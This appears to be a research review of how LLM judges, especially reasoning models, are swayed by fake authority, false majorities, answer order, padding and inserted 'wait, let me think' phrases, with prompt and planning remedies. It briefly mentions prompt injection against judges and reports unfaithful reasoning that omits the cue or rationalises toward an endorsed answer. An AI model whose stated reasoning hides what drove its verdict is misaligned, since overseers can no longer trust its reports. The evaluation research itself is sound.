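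In a history example, R1 has to pick the long-term effect of Tsar Alexander II's emancipation of the serfs. It doubts the option saying that serfs abandoned farming, because most stayed on the land. But a fictional Harvard professor has endorsed that option, and R1 chooses it while admitting that it isn't confident.

In the serfs case, R1 has a good objection but overrides it. In the Corelli case, it changes its criteria until the endorsed answer wins, and the comparison looks sensible to anyone who reads only the last few lines. More thinking could make the second kind of error harder to spot, since it gives the judge more room to find reasons.

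The researchers present selected examples and don't count how often each pattern occurs. Written reasoning can also misstate how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) notes that models given a biasing cue often leave it out of their reasoning. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that labels naming an expert as an answer's author changed model judges' verdicts, and that the judges' explanations often didn't mention the labels. Reading R1's thoughts will therefore catch only some cases of deference.

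### When a citation backfires

On the preference sets, false authority often had the opposite effect. R1's accuracy on Emerton rose from 0.68 to 0.81 when the worse answer carried a fake endorsement. The robustness rate of 0.79 implies that about 17 verdicts switched away from the endorsed answer and 4 switched to it. On the other three sets, R1's accuracy changed by no more than 3 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the reference leads the judge to check the answer more carefully. But GPT-4o improved just as much on Emerton, from 0.66 to 0.80, apparently without writing any reasoning.

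The wording of the cue may matter more than the subject matter. In the published preference example, the question is about a Rolling Stones concert, and the worse answer ends with a reference to an unrelated book, *Principles of Information Verification*, which makes the answer look padded. In the exam example, a named Harvard professor states which option is correct, which is testimony about the answer itself. The researchers treat both cues as authority and attribute the different results to the subject matter, but they changed the subject and the cue together.

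*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) found the same backlash in a newer panel of judges. It compared three diffusion models, which fill in a block of text over several passes, with three ordinary models, which write one token at a time. It added fake citations to answers from the Emerton and Orca datasets. About three in ten verdicts changed, and 89% of those changes went against the answer with the citation.

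Diffusion judges changed fewer verdicts than ordinary ones, and their robustness to fake citations was about 8 points higher. But most of their overall advantage exists because one ordinary judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, performed poorly. Without it, the diffusion judges' lead across the nine biases tested shrinks from 4.7 points to 0.8, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Casu and colleagues don't say which of the six judges were thinking. Nemotron-3-Super may have been, since LM Studio's *nemotron 3 super* page lists its thinking as on by default, though users can switch it off (NVIDIA, 2026). Gemma 4 apparently did little thinking before its verdicts. In a speed test that cut its output off after 64 tokens, it still gave a verdict on 136 of 150 pairs. Since the backlash appeared across the whole panel, it probably doesn't depend on extended thinking.

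These results also complicate the older finding that judges favor answers with fake references, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) traces to work from 2024. Ye and colleagues reported a low robustness rate for ChatGPT against fake citations, but that rate doesn't show whether its verdicts moved toward or away from the answers with those citations.

A judge can also overreact to a fake citation, which is a fair reason to mark an answer down but not to think its content false. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on true claims and found that adding a fabricated citation made every one of them more likely to deny the claim, by 3 to 22 percentage points. A judge with that habit could correctly identify a fake citation and still reject a true answer because of it.

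### "Wait, let me think"

Wang and colleagues also noticed that R1 tends to favour whichever answer comes last. They suspected it treats earlier text as a draft and later text as the conclusion, because the reasoning comes before the answer in its training examples. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek models then chose the later answer more often, an effect they call superficial reflection bias.

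They describe it as a weakness of reasoning models, but V3 behaved the same way. V3 also preferred the last answer much more strongly than R1 did, even without the added phrase. On average across the preference sets, V3 was 34.5 points more accurate when the right answer came last than when it came first, compared with 11 points for R1.

Thinking also helped against irrelevant remarks. When the researchers wrote that the right answer "will go hiking this weekend", V3 lost 30 points on Emerton and R1 lost 12. In one case, R1's reasoning described the remark as irrelevant and possibly a typo, but R1 still chose the wrong answer.

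The follow-up tested imitation reflection on all 17 models. Wang, Tang and colleagues began with history questions, placing "let me think" after the right answer and before the wrong one. Accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.83 for o1, from 0.77 to 0.67 for o1-mini, and by one point for GPT-4o. It rose from 0.77 to 0.81 for R1 and from 0.82 to 0.85 for V3.

The researchers conclude that reasoning models are more susceptible, but this depends on the measure. Over eight sets and three kinds of phrase, the reasoning models lost an average of 5.5 points of accuracy, while the ordinary models lost 6.6. The reasoning models changed more verdicts, with an average robustness rate of 0.79 against 0.84. But the researchers report no baseline from repeated runs, so some of the extra changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

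The published reasoning also gives less support than the paper claims. In an example about what proteins do, a reasoning model picks the correct description both times, but the paper says the phrase flips its answer to the wrong option. The letter changes from B to A only because the options have swapped places.

Imitation reflection is a narrow test of whether style misleads a judge. Longer or more polished answers are a wider problem. In *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning judges still have strong biases towards superficial quality.

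### Three changes to the prompt

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies, all of them additions to the prompt. One was a warning to resist popular opinion, check experts' claims, ignore the order of the answers and stay on topic. Another told the judge to reflect on whether it was biased and adjust if so, without naming any bias. The last gave it five worked examples of each bias. R1's accuracy changed as follows:

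| Cue and test set | No cue | Cue | Cue with warning | Cue with reflection | Cue with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, Truthy-DPO | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Majority, chemistry | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Authority, Truthy-DPO | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Authority, chemistry | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The gains from the worked examples are suspiciously large. With the examples, all five judges were more accurate on Truthy-DPO when shown a false majority than they had been with no majority. A judge that had only learned to ignore the majority should return to its original accuracy. In the published examples, the majority or the expert is always wrong, so the judges may have learned to pick the other answer, a rule that would score 100% on a two-answer test where the endorsement is always false.

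The researchers say reflection works particularly well for reasoning models because they are better at examining their own thinking. Averaged over the table's four rows, R1 gained about 6 points from reflection and V3 gained between 5 and 6. The distilled model gained 11 and plain Llama gained 16, so neither comparison supports the claim.

The follow-up reports that asking reasoning models to reflect can lower their average accuracy on Truthy-DPO by as much as 8 points. The 8-point drop occurred in one condition and comes entirely from o1-mini, whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.20. The other nine reasoning models stayed level on average, and R1 rose from 0.64 to 0.67.

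Wang and colleagues chose Truthy-DPO for these tests as the preference set where judges were most vulnerable, but of the four sets, it was the one where judges were least vulnerable to the majority cue. Nobody has shown that the remedies would work on Emerton, where R1 lost 36 points.

The tests also leave out endorsements that deserve some weight. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) varied the endorser's expertise across four levels and found a hierarchy in how much models deferred to them. Some hierarchy is sensible, because a cardiologist's view of a heart drug is evidence even when the judge can't check it. To find out whether a prompt has made a judge more discerning, an experimenter would need to have the expert endorse the right answer in half the items.

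## The same model judging with thinking on and off

A difference between R1's and V3's verdicts may come from R1's further training rather than its thinking. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch thinking on or off in the same model.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, as judges with thinking on and off. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, hard chat (where the answers differ in subtle ways), safety and reasoning. The prompt was the same in both modes, and each pair appeared in both orders.

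Thinking raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7% while using about 1.8 times as much computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead of turning thinking on used about eight times as much computation and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. Thinking helped the 0.6B model with ordinary chat and reasoning, but the model's accuracy stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety with thinking on or off.

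The researchers then tested whether misleading cues changed the 4B model's verdicts. They swapped the order of the answers, falsely claimed that a majority preferred one of them, or attributed one to ChatGPT or a human expert. They also tried demographic labels and an irrelevant remark about volunteering at an animal shelter, and had another model pad the worse answer. Averaged over the six tests, the robustness rate was 85.3% without thinking and 91.1% with it. Padding misled the model most, but thinking raised the rate on that test from 73.9% to 83.5%.

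The averages don't show the large differences between the parts of RewardBench. The robustness rates below cover five cues and exclude padding, which the researchers tested only on hard chat and reasoning.

| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy, thinking off → on | Robustness rate, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% → 96.1% | 95.1% → 95.3% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% → 78.8% | 80.2% → 85.0% |
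| Safety | 84.2% → 87.7% | 92.0% → 94.1% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% → 96.1% | 83.2% → 96.1% |

Thinking added the most robustness where it also added the most accuracy. The two are linked because a judge that is right on 96% of pairs both with and without a cue can change at most 8% of its verdicts. On ordinary chat, thinking made almost no difference. On hard chat, the judge's robustness rate against author labels was slightly lower with thinking (83.7%) than without it (85.7%).

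### Larger models and BiasBench

Huang and colleagues compared larger judges: V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, and the ordinary and thinking versions of two Qwen3 models with 30 and 80 billion parameters. The developers trained each version separately, so these pairs are less closely matched than a single model with thinking switched on and off.

All four reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts on RewardBench, by 1 to 4 points, and three beat them on JudgeBench, by 3 to 19 points. The fourth, R1, scored 3.7 points below V3 on JudgeBench, which Huang and colleagues attribute to R1 hallucinating more often on knowledge questions.

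Reasoning models were also better at applying a stated criterion. The researchers collected pairs in which human raters preferred one answer overall but scored the other higher on a single quality. In one pair, raters preferred a short advertising headline for a house in Seattle but scored a wordier reply higher for helpfulness. A good judge should choose the headline when asked which answer is better overall and the wordier reply when asked only about helpfulness. Among pairs where the judge got the overall verdict right, R1 switched to the other answer 95.2% of the time and V3 87.8%. The other three reasoning models also switched more often than their counterparts, by 2 to 9 percentage points.

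Three of the four reasoning models were harder to attack with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to the judge in the text it reads. The fourth, QwQ, did slightly worse than Qwen2.5 on average because of an attack that combined several tricks.

BiasBench gave the opposite result. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built this test from 80 handmade or hand-edited pairs after looking for patterns that misled several judges. In each pair, the worse answer has a feature that tends to attract judges. The table shows how many verdicts the judges got right:

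| Type of item | What the worse answer does | Items | V3 → R1 | Qwen2.5 → QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Goes on for longer | 17 | 15 → 10 | 12 → 9 |
| Concreteness | Adds figures, citations or technical terms | 14 | 13 → 10 | 14 → 11 |
| Content continuation | Continues the user's text instead of doing the task | 12 | 10 → 5 | 11 → 8 |
| Empty reference | Invents the contents of a text the user didn't supply | 13 | 12 → 12 | 13 → 12 |
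| Nested instruction | Answers a question inside the user's text | 12 | 8 → 8 | 9 → 7 |
| Familiar knowledge | Gives a familiar fact or saying that doesn't fit the request | 12 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 |
| All | | 80 | 65 → 52 | 66 → 54 |

With 80 items, each verdict is worth 1.25 points. R1 scored 65.0% and V3 scored 81.25%, so R1 got 13 more verdicts wrong. QwQ scored 67.5% and Qwen2.5 scored 82.5%, a difference of 12 verdicts. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. The Qwen3 models got only three and four more verdicts wrong with thinking on than with it off, which could easily be chance.

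The concreteness items pair a specific, authoritative-sounding answer with a better one. R1 and QwQ each got three more of these wrong than their counterparts did, which is weak evidence that thinking makes a judge more likely to choose the authoritative-sounding answer. Park and colleagues recommend BiasBench only as a supporting test, because its examples may lack variety and real models may not produce such deceptive answers.

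When the user asked for a summary but supplied no text, both reasoning models usually preferred the answer that pointed this out to one that summarised an imaginary text. In these items, though, a judge can tell from the request alone that the text is missing.

### Why LLMBar scores rise

On LLMBar, another test with attractive wrong answers, all four reasoning models did better than their counterparts. Huang and colleagues used its 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer is often polished but doesn't follow the instruction. Some of the worse answers respond to a slightly different request, like the losing answers in J1's training data. QwQ scored 79.3% to Qwen2.5's 67.7%, and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B scored 83.1% to the ordinary version's 59.3%. R1 scored only slightly higher than V3, 79.0% to 76.5%, a difference of eight verdicts.

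Huang and colleagues attribute the two results to how reasoning models judge. These models keep returning to the requirements of the task, which helps them notice when an answer addresses the wrong question. But they also tend to score answers against a list of qualities, which rewards length and detail. Suppose someone asks when a museum opens. One answer gives the right time, and the other gives the wrong time along with the museum's history and visitor numbers. A judge that gives separate marks for accuracy, detail and thoroughness may prefer the second answer, even though the user needs the right time.

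This explanation fits the length and concreteness items but not the content-continuation items, where R1 got 5 of 12 right and V3 got 10. The worse answer in those items fails to do what the user asked, which is the kind of mistake LLMBar tests. R1 also did worse than V3 on the largest of LLMBar's four adversarial subsets, judging 94 of 134 items correctly to V3's 102. The prompts may partly explain the split, since Huang and colleagues mostly used each benchmark's default prompt and the judges may have received different advice across benchmarks about what to value.

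### Can both studies be right?

Model family seems to matter more than model size in explaining why thinking helped in one study and hurt in the other. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B are about the same size, but with thinking on, QwQ-32B lost 12 verdicts on BiasBench and Qwen3-30B lost three. R1, which is many times larger, lost 13. Qwen3 is the only family both studies tested, and its BiasBench losses are so small that the studies barely disagree about it. Size could still explain the difference, because Jayarao and colleagues ran their bias tests on a 4B judge and neither study ran that model on BiasBench.

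Another difference is that the BiasBench study measured whether verdicts were correct, while the Qwen3 tests measured whether they stayed the same. Thinking could therefore have made Qwen3-4B more consistent without making it more accurate. Jayarao and colleagues' figures can partly show whether that happened.

On reasoning questions, the judge with thinking on was right 96.1% of the time before padding and kept 95.1% of its verdicts afterwards. Even if every changed verdict went from right to wrong, it would still be right 91.1% of the time. With thinking off, the judge was right 77.1% of the time before padding and kept 88.3% of its verdicts, so it would reach only 88.8% even if every change corrected a mistake. If the padded questions were about as hard as the rest, thinking made the judge both more accurate and more consistent on them. On hard chat, both modes changed far more verdicts,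 and the same calculation can't show which was more accurate.

The results of the Qwen3 study and BiasBench may differ partly because thinking protects against some cues and not others. Most of the cues in the Qwen3 study come from outside the answers, such as their order or a label, while BiasBench varies the answers themselves. But the results also differ on length, which both studies tested. Thinking helped Qwen3-4B resist padding, while R1 and QwQ got five and three more length items wrong than their counterparts, possibly because Jayarao and colleagues padded only answers to questions with verifiable solutions, where thinking should help most. Giving the same judges padded answers to both verifiable and open-ended questions would test this.

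### Twelve cues tested separately

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the kind of cue, using a larger benchmark that covers twelve types of judging bias with 291 to 500 test items for each. Two of the researchers had also worked on the BiasBench comparison.

Seven types concern surface qualities of an answer, such as length, formatting and a confident tone. For these, a model rewrote human-rated pairs to add the quality to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97. The other five types are a false majority, imitation reflection, the order of the answers, and statements of the writer's gender or race.

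Zhou and colleagues criticise measures of plain consistency because they mix bias with ordinary mistakes. They use a bias sensitivity rate instead:

verdicts that were right before the cue and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before the cue

The rate was 11.8% for R1 and 12.3% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, compared with 26.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps reduce bias. But Kimi-K2, a strong model that doesn't use extended thinking, scored 12.4%, which is too close to R1's rate to count as a difference. The non-reasoning models that did much worse were small or old, so their general weakness could explain the gap.

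R1 and Kimi-K2 had similar overall rates but different weaknesses. R1 was more vulnerable to six of the seven surface qualities. When the worse answer contained more specific details, 10.0% of R1's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 1.4% of Kimi-K2's. When the worse answer was longer, the rates were 22.5% for R1 and 13.0% for Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2 was much more sensitive to the order of the answers (25.4%, compared with 7.9% for R1) and to a false majority (22.6%, compared with 15.1%). The last result is consistent with data from Wang and colleagues, in which R1 resisted a false majority better than V3 did.

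So R1's weakness on BiasBench and Qwen3's resistance to order and majority cues with thinking on may both be real. The comparison between R1 and Kimi-K2 is only suggestive, because different developers trained them.

The bias sensitivity rate also leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to right after the cue. If changes in both directions are counted, R1 had a net loss of 222 right verdicts out of 4,504 and Kimi-K2 lost only 97, so Kimi-K2, the ordinary model, was more robust by this measure.

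### PlanJudge: choosing the criteria first

If reasoning judges make mistakes because they reward the wrong qualities, better criteria should help. Huang and colleagues tested this with PlanJudge, a method that splits judging into two steps and needs no training.

The judge first reads the user's question and writes a plan for evaluating answers to it, which may include a reference answer. Unlike J1, it writes this plan before seeing the two answers. It then receives the plan and both answers, and compares the answers by following the plan step by step. The second prompt includes instructions to stick to the plan and not to let the length of the answers influence the evaluation.

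*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper from Meta, had already trained a judge to write and carry out such plans, and that judge scored 93.9 on RewardBench. V3 scored 93.1 with PlanJudge, without training.

Huang and colleagues compared three sources for the plan: guidance written by the researchers for each type of problem, a plan written by the judge, and a combination of the two. The BiasBench scores were:

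| Judge | No plan | Researchers' plan | Judge's own plan | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00 | 75.00 | 81.25 | 97.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 93.59 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.50 | 82.50 | 83.75 | 95.00 |

The combined plan added 11 to 32.5 points and left each reasoning model within 1.5 points of its counterpart. On this test, the criteria mattered far more than whether the judge used extended thinking. The combined plan also raised all four judges' scores by 4 to 10 points on LLMBar and by 0.4 to 3.4 points on RewardBench.

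Hints in the researchers' guidance may partly explain the near-perfect scores. Huang and colleagues published the guidance only for RewardBench, and it includes descriptions of the winning answers. For ordinary chat, it describes the inferior response as "typically brief" and lacking detail. Similar guidance for BiasBench could have included an instruction to distrust long or detailed answers. A developer with a new set of answers wouldn't know in advance which features the bad ones share.

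Having each judge use its own plan is a fairer test. With one, R1 and QwQ each got 13 more verdicts right, which brought R1 level with V3 and put QwQ ahead of Qwen2.5. The plan didn't help V3, and Qwen2.5 got six fewer right. Reasoning models apparently gain more from settling the criteria before they read the answers, perhaps because they are better at following criteria. The instruction to ignore length may also have contributed, since Huang and colleagues didn't test it without a plan.

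Jayarao and colleagues found something similar on safety questions, where the right verdict depends on a policy about what to refuse. Giving Qwen3-4B a detailed scoring guide raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3% without thinking, while thinking without the guide raised it only to 87.7%. The 0.6B model's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0% with the guide.

Training experiments by Zhou and colleagues also suggest that a judge benefits more from learning what to ignore than from learning to write out its reasoning. They first showed Qwen2.5-7B examples of written reasoning about pairs of answers in which the worse answer had misleading features, then trained it on such pairs. Its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The rate was 20.7% when they left the misleading pairs out of the training data, and 14.3% when they kept those pairs but started the model on bare verdicts instead of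 written reasoning. The training covered the same types of bias as the test, so these results don't show how the judge would handle a type of misleading feature missing from its training.

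## Whether a longer thinking budget keeps helping

Switching thinking on and off shows whether a judge benefits from thinking at all, but not what happens when a judge that already thinks for 1,000 tokens is allowed 10,000. To find that out, researchers have to run the same model with a smaller and a larger budget. Some also force a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped, usually by suppressing its end-of-thinking marker and inserting "Wait". People often cite one of these comparisons as evidence about another, but their results differ.

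### Thinking on or off

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges of three sizes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. It also compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on R1's outputs.

| Judge | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens used, on relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1× |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3× |
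| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4× |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its R1-trained version | 67.3% | 79.9% | 4.1× |

The non-thinking judges were still prompted to give a short explanation, so these gains are in addition to any from brief reasoning. The gains were largest in mathematics and code. Thinking helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

In one mathematics pair, thinking protected a judge from a persuasive wrong answer. The problem required finding how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. With thinking off, the judge chose the wrong answer because that answer's explanation was more detailed and convincing. With thinking on, the judge worked out that there are seven multiples of 7 up to 50 and that 49 counts twice, which makes eight, and it rejected the answer that had undercounted.

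On a medical question about tuning forks and other tests, thinking made the judgment worse. The non-thinking judge chose the right answer, though partly for the weak reason that it was more detailed. The thinking judge treated the question as mainly about vibration sense and marked the right answer down for not addressing it. Zhang and colleagues classify this as thinking that brings in irrelevant considerations.

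### A router that decides when to think

Since thinking is expensive and sometimes useless, Zhang and colleagues built RACER, a small neural network that decides for each pair whether the judge should think. To train it, they ran about 40,000 pairs through the judge in both modes and recorded which verdicts were right and how many tokens each one took. The network reads a numerical representation of the question and both answers. Its training rewards right verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget, so in effect it learns to turn thinking on when

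p₁ − p₀ > λ(c₁ − c₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the judge's chances of being right with and without thinking, c₁ and c₀ are the amounts of compute used, and λ is the weight given to compute, which rises when the budget is tight. If thinking uses 6 units, not thinking uses 1, and λ is 0.01, thinking is worthwhile only when it raises the judge's chances by more than 5 percentage points. It would be worthwhile for a mathematics pair where the chances rise from 70% to 90%, but not for a chat pair where they rise from 92% to 94%.

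The router must also handle pairs unlike those it trained on, so training gives extra weight to pairs the judge got wrong. In the benchmark tests, each of these pairs had about 2.7 times the weight of a pair the judge got right. An optional adjustment gives extra weight to pairs that need more compute, which makes the router less likely to exceed its budget but lowers its accuracy.

With the two Llama judges, the RACER router reached 80.9% accuracy using 2.9 times the tokens of the non-thinking judge. Thinking every time reached 79.9% using 4.1 times the tokens, and choosing at random when to think reached 76.1% using about 3.2 times. RACER's one-point lead over constant thinking is small, but it could only get that lead by skipping thinking on some pairs where thinking would have led to the wrong verdict.

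The Qwen3 judges were poor at deciding for themselves when to think. When the researchers asked each model whether it needed to think about a pair, the answer was yes at least 99.5% of the time.

### More effort on research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) varied how much a judge thinks on *TASTE*, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs where a researcher was confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

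Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the labels on 48% of pairs at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. When it scored each proposal separately, its match rate rose from 46% to 58%. Baig and colleagues tested five models at several effort levels, and Fable 5 was the only one that improved in both formats.

This is weak evidence that a larger budget helps. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so one of five models could easily gain 12 points by luck. The result in the second format makes luck a less likely explanation, but that format uses the same proposals and labels. Fable 5 also scored no better than chance at low effort, and with more thinking it scored only slightly above chance.

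Even at maximum effort, Fable 5 had trouble applying the criteria. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and judges were instructed not to focus on how well it did so. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues hid the motivating question, models gained an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs. As with PlanJudge, changing what the judge focused on seems to have mattered at least as much as how long it thought.

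The budgets may also have been too small. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that Fable used very few tokens and couldn't search the web. Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even at maximum effort, though both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

None of these experiments varied the thinking budget while a judge read confident but partial answers. Researchers have compared budgets on clinical notes with one fact removed, and have varied reasoning effort in judges that provide training rewards, but neither is quite the same test. There is more evidence from question answering, but it is indirect because a model answering a question isn't reading someone else's argument.

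### Longer thinking about facts

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions to answer from memory. To make the models think longer, they raised the effort setting or the token budget, or inserted "Wait", depending on the model. Most models did not become consistently more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed.

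Longer thinking brought some gains at the low end. GPT-5 improved by 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on multi-step questions, then stopped improving. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on simple factual questions between 256 and 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short. Zhao and colleagues also note that thinking can still be better than not thinking on these questions, although further increases bring little.

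Longer thinking changed how willing the models were to answer. The prompt told most of them to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. At higher effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to an additional 25% of simple factual questions, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at higher effort, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided an error, it did so by declining to answer. A larger thinking budget could similarly lower a judge's threshold for objecting.

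Zhao and colleagues argue that more thinking must eventually stop improving accuracy on facts that can't be inferred from the question, such as a stranger's birthday. Thinking only processes information the model already has, so it can't add information about the answer. This puts a ceiling on accuracy but doesn't show how much thinking a model needs to reach it.

The ceiling matters most for a judge when the missing fact is obscure. No amount of thinking will reveal a drug interaction that the model never learned. But a sceptical judge can discount selectively sourced evidence without knowing what was left out, and a larger thinking budget might give it time to do so.

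### Changing a right answer to a wrong one

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked how answers to competition mathematics problems changed as the thinking budget grew from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the model off when it reached the budget and inserted "Wait" if it tried to stop sooner. The model's thinking was therefore interrupted at the low end of the range and forced to continue at the high end.

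A 32-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, 53.8% at 8,000, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. Nearly all the improvement came from raising the budget to 8,000 tokens. On a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, the easiest needed about 1,000 tokens and the hardest about 7,500.

The researchers also counted answers that flipped. From 8,000 tokens onwards, they report 61 flips from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and conclude that further thinking does more harm than good. These counts can't be right as described, because they would leave the model with 18 fewer right answers at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000, yet its accuracy rose by about a point. The accuracy figures suggest that thinking beyond 8,000 tokens made very little difference.

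Harmful flips do happen, though. Zhou, Ling and colleagues read 80 of them and found that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer of 220 within 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had decided it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198.

They also looked at 312 runs in which the model thought for more than 8,000 tokens on its own. Accuracy was 52.1% for runs of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for runs of 12,000 to 16,000. They take this to confirm that the decline isn't a side effect of inserting "Wait". But a model probably thinks longest about the problems it finds hardest, so those runs would be less accurate even if the extra thinking did no harm.

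Longer thinking does the clearest damage when small models are forced to keep going. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly inserted "Wait" into the thinking of a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it solved school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. This is weak evidence about ordinary judges with generous budgets, because they can stop when they have finished.

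Ghosal and colleagues think forced thinking works by making answers more varied. In their simplified model, answers follow a bell curve, and so does the score an answer receives. The average score is proportional to

(1/√s) × exp(−d²/2s)

where d is the distance between the model's typical answer and the best one, and s is the sum of the two curves' variances. The score is highest when s = d². If d is 3, more variety helps until s reaches 9 and hurts after that. If the typical answer is already the best one, more variety can only hurt. When the researchers measured the spread of the 1.5B model's answers, it did grow as they added more "Wait"s.

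They recommend using the same tokens for several separate attempts and taking a majority vote, which improved accuracy by as much as 20%. For a judge, this would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't help if the judge overlooks the same warning on every attempt.

### Settling early and then finding reasons

Another explanation is that a model settles on an answer early and spends the rest of its thinking gathering support for it. Zhao and colleagues found an example in gpt-oss-20b's thinking about when an AI researcher received an award. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", cited a CV and a list of winners it could not open, and ended up fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong.

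They also located where wrong final answers first appeared in the thinking. On simple factual questions, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, which they describe as appearing earlier. But the thinking was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer appeared after more tokens and was followed by far more thinking. For example, if the thinking took 1,000 tokens at low effort and 8,000 at high effort, the wrong answer would first appear after about 460 and 1,400 tokens, respectively.

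We would expect this pattern from a model that settles on an answer and then argues for it, but also from one that is really checking a candidate answer. Right answers may also appear early. The harmful flips in mathematics are a different failure, because a model that only defended its first answer would never abandon a right one.

A judge that settles on a persuasive answer and defends it won't recover with a larger budget, while one that keeps reconsidering might correct a bad first impression or abandon a good one. In the Corelli example, R1 did some of both when it dropped its first assessment and then found reasons for the endorsed answer.

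### Testing judges for rationalisation

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for this kind of rationalisation in judges. For most of their tests, one language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so that neither had better content. In some conditions, the researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program, which copies sentences from the source. In others, they swapped the labels, replaced them with uninformative badges or left them out. In a final condition, they collected a verdict under the swapped labels and then corrected the labels. Since the texts stayed the same, any effect had to come from the labels.

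Five ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the summaries under three prompts. One asked for a direct verdict and a brief explanation. Another told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The last had the judge write notes with quotations first, then score the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change. In further tests, the researchers padded one summary or made its wording more confident. The ranges below cover the five judges:

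| Result | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Locked notes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed after label correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift towards the confident summary (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Ties declared when there were no labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |

The judges were more easily swayed by padding and confident wording when they went through criteria than when they gave a direct verdict. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that judges who mark answers against a list of qualities reward length and detail. Locking the notes nearly eliminated both effects. But a judge that calls almost everything a tie is also hard to sway, and the main tests used pairs of summaries that deserved a tie. The result would be more impressive if the judge with locked notes could also resist padding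 when one summary was better.

The evidence about labels is less convincing. Under the original labels, direct verdicts moved only towards the summary those labels favoured. If the labels had caused this, swapping them should have moved verdicts towards the other summary, but it hardly did. Judges may also have changed their verdicts after a correction because they took it as a hint that they were wrong.

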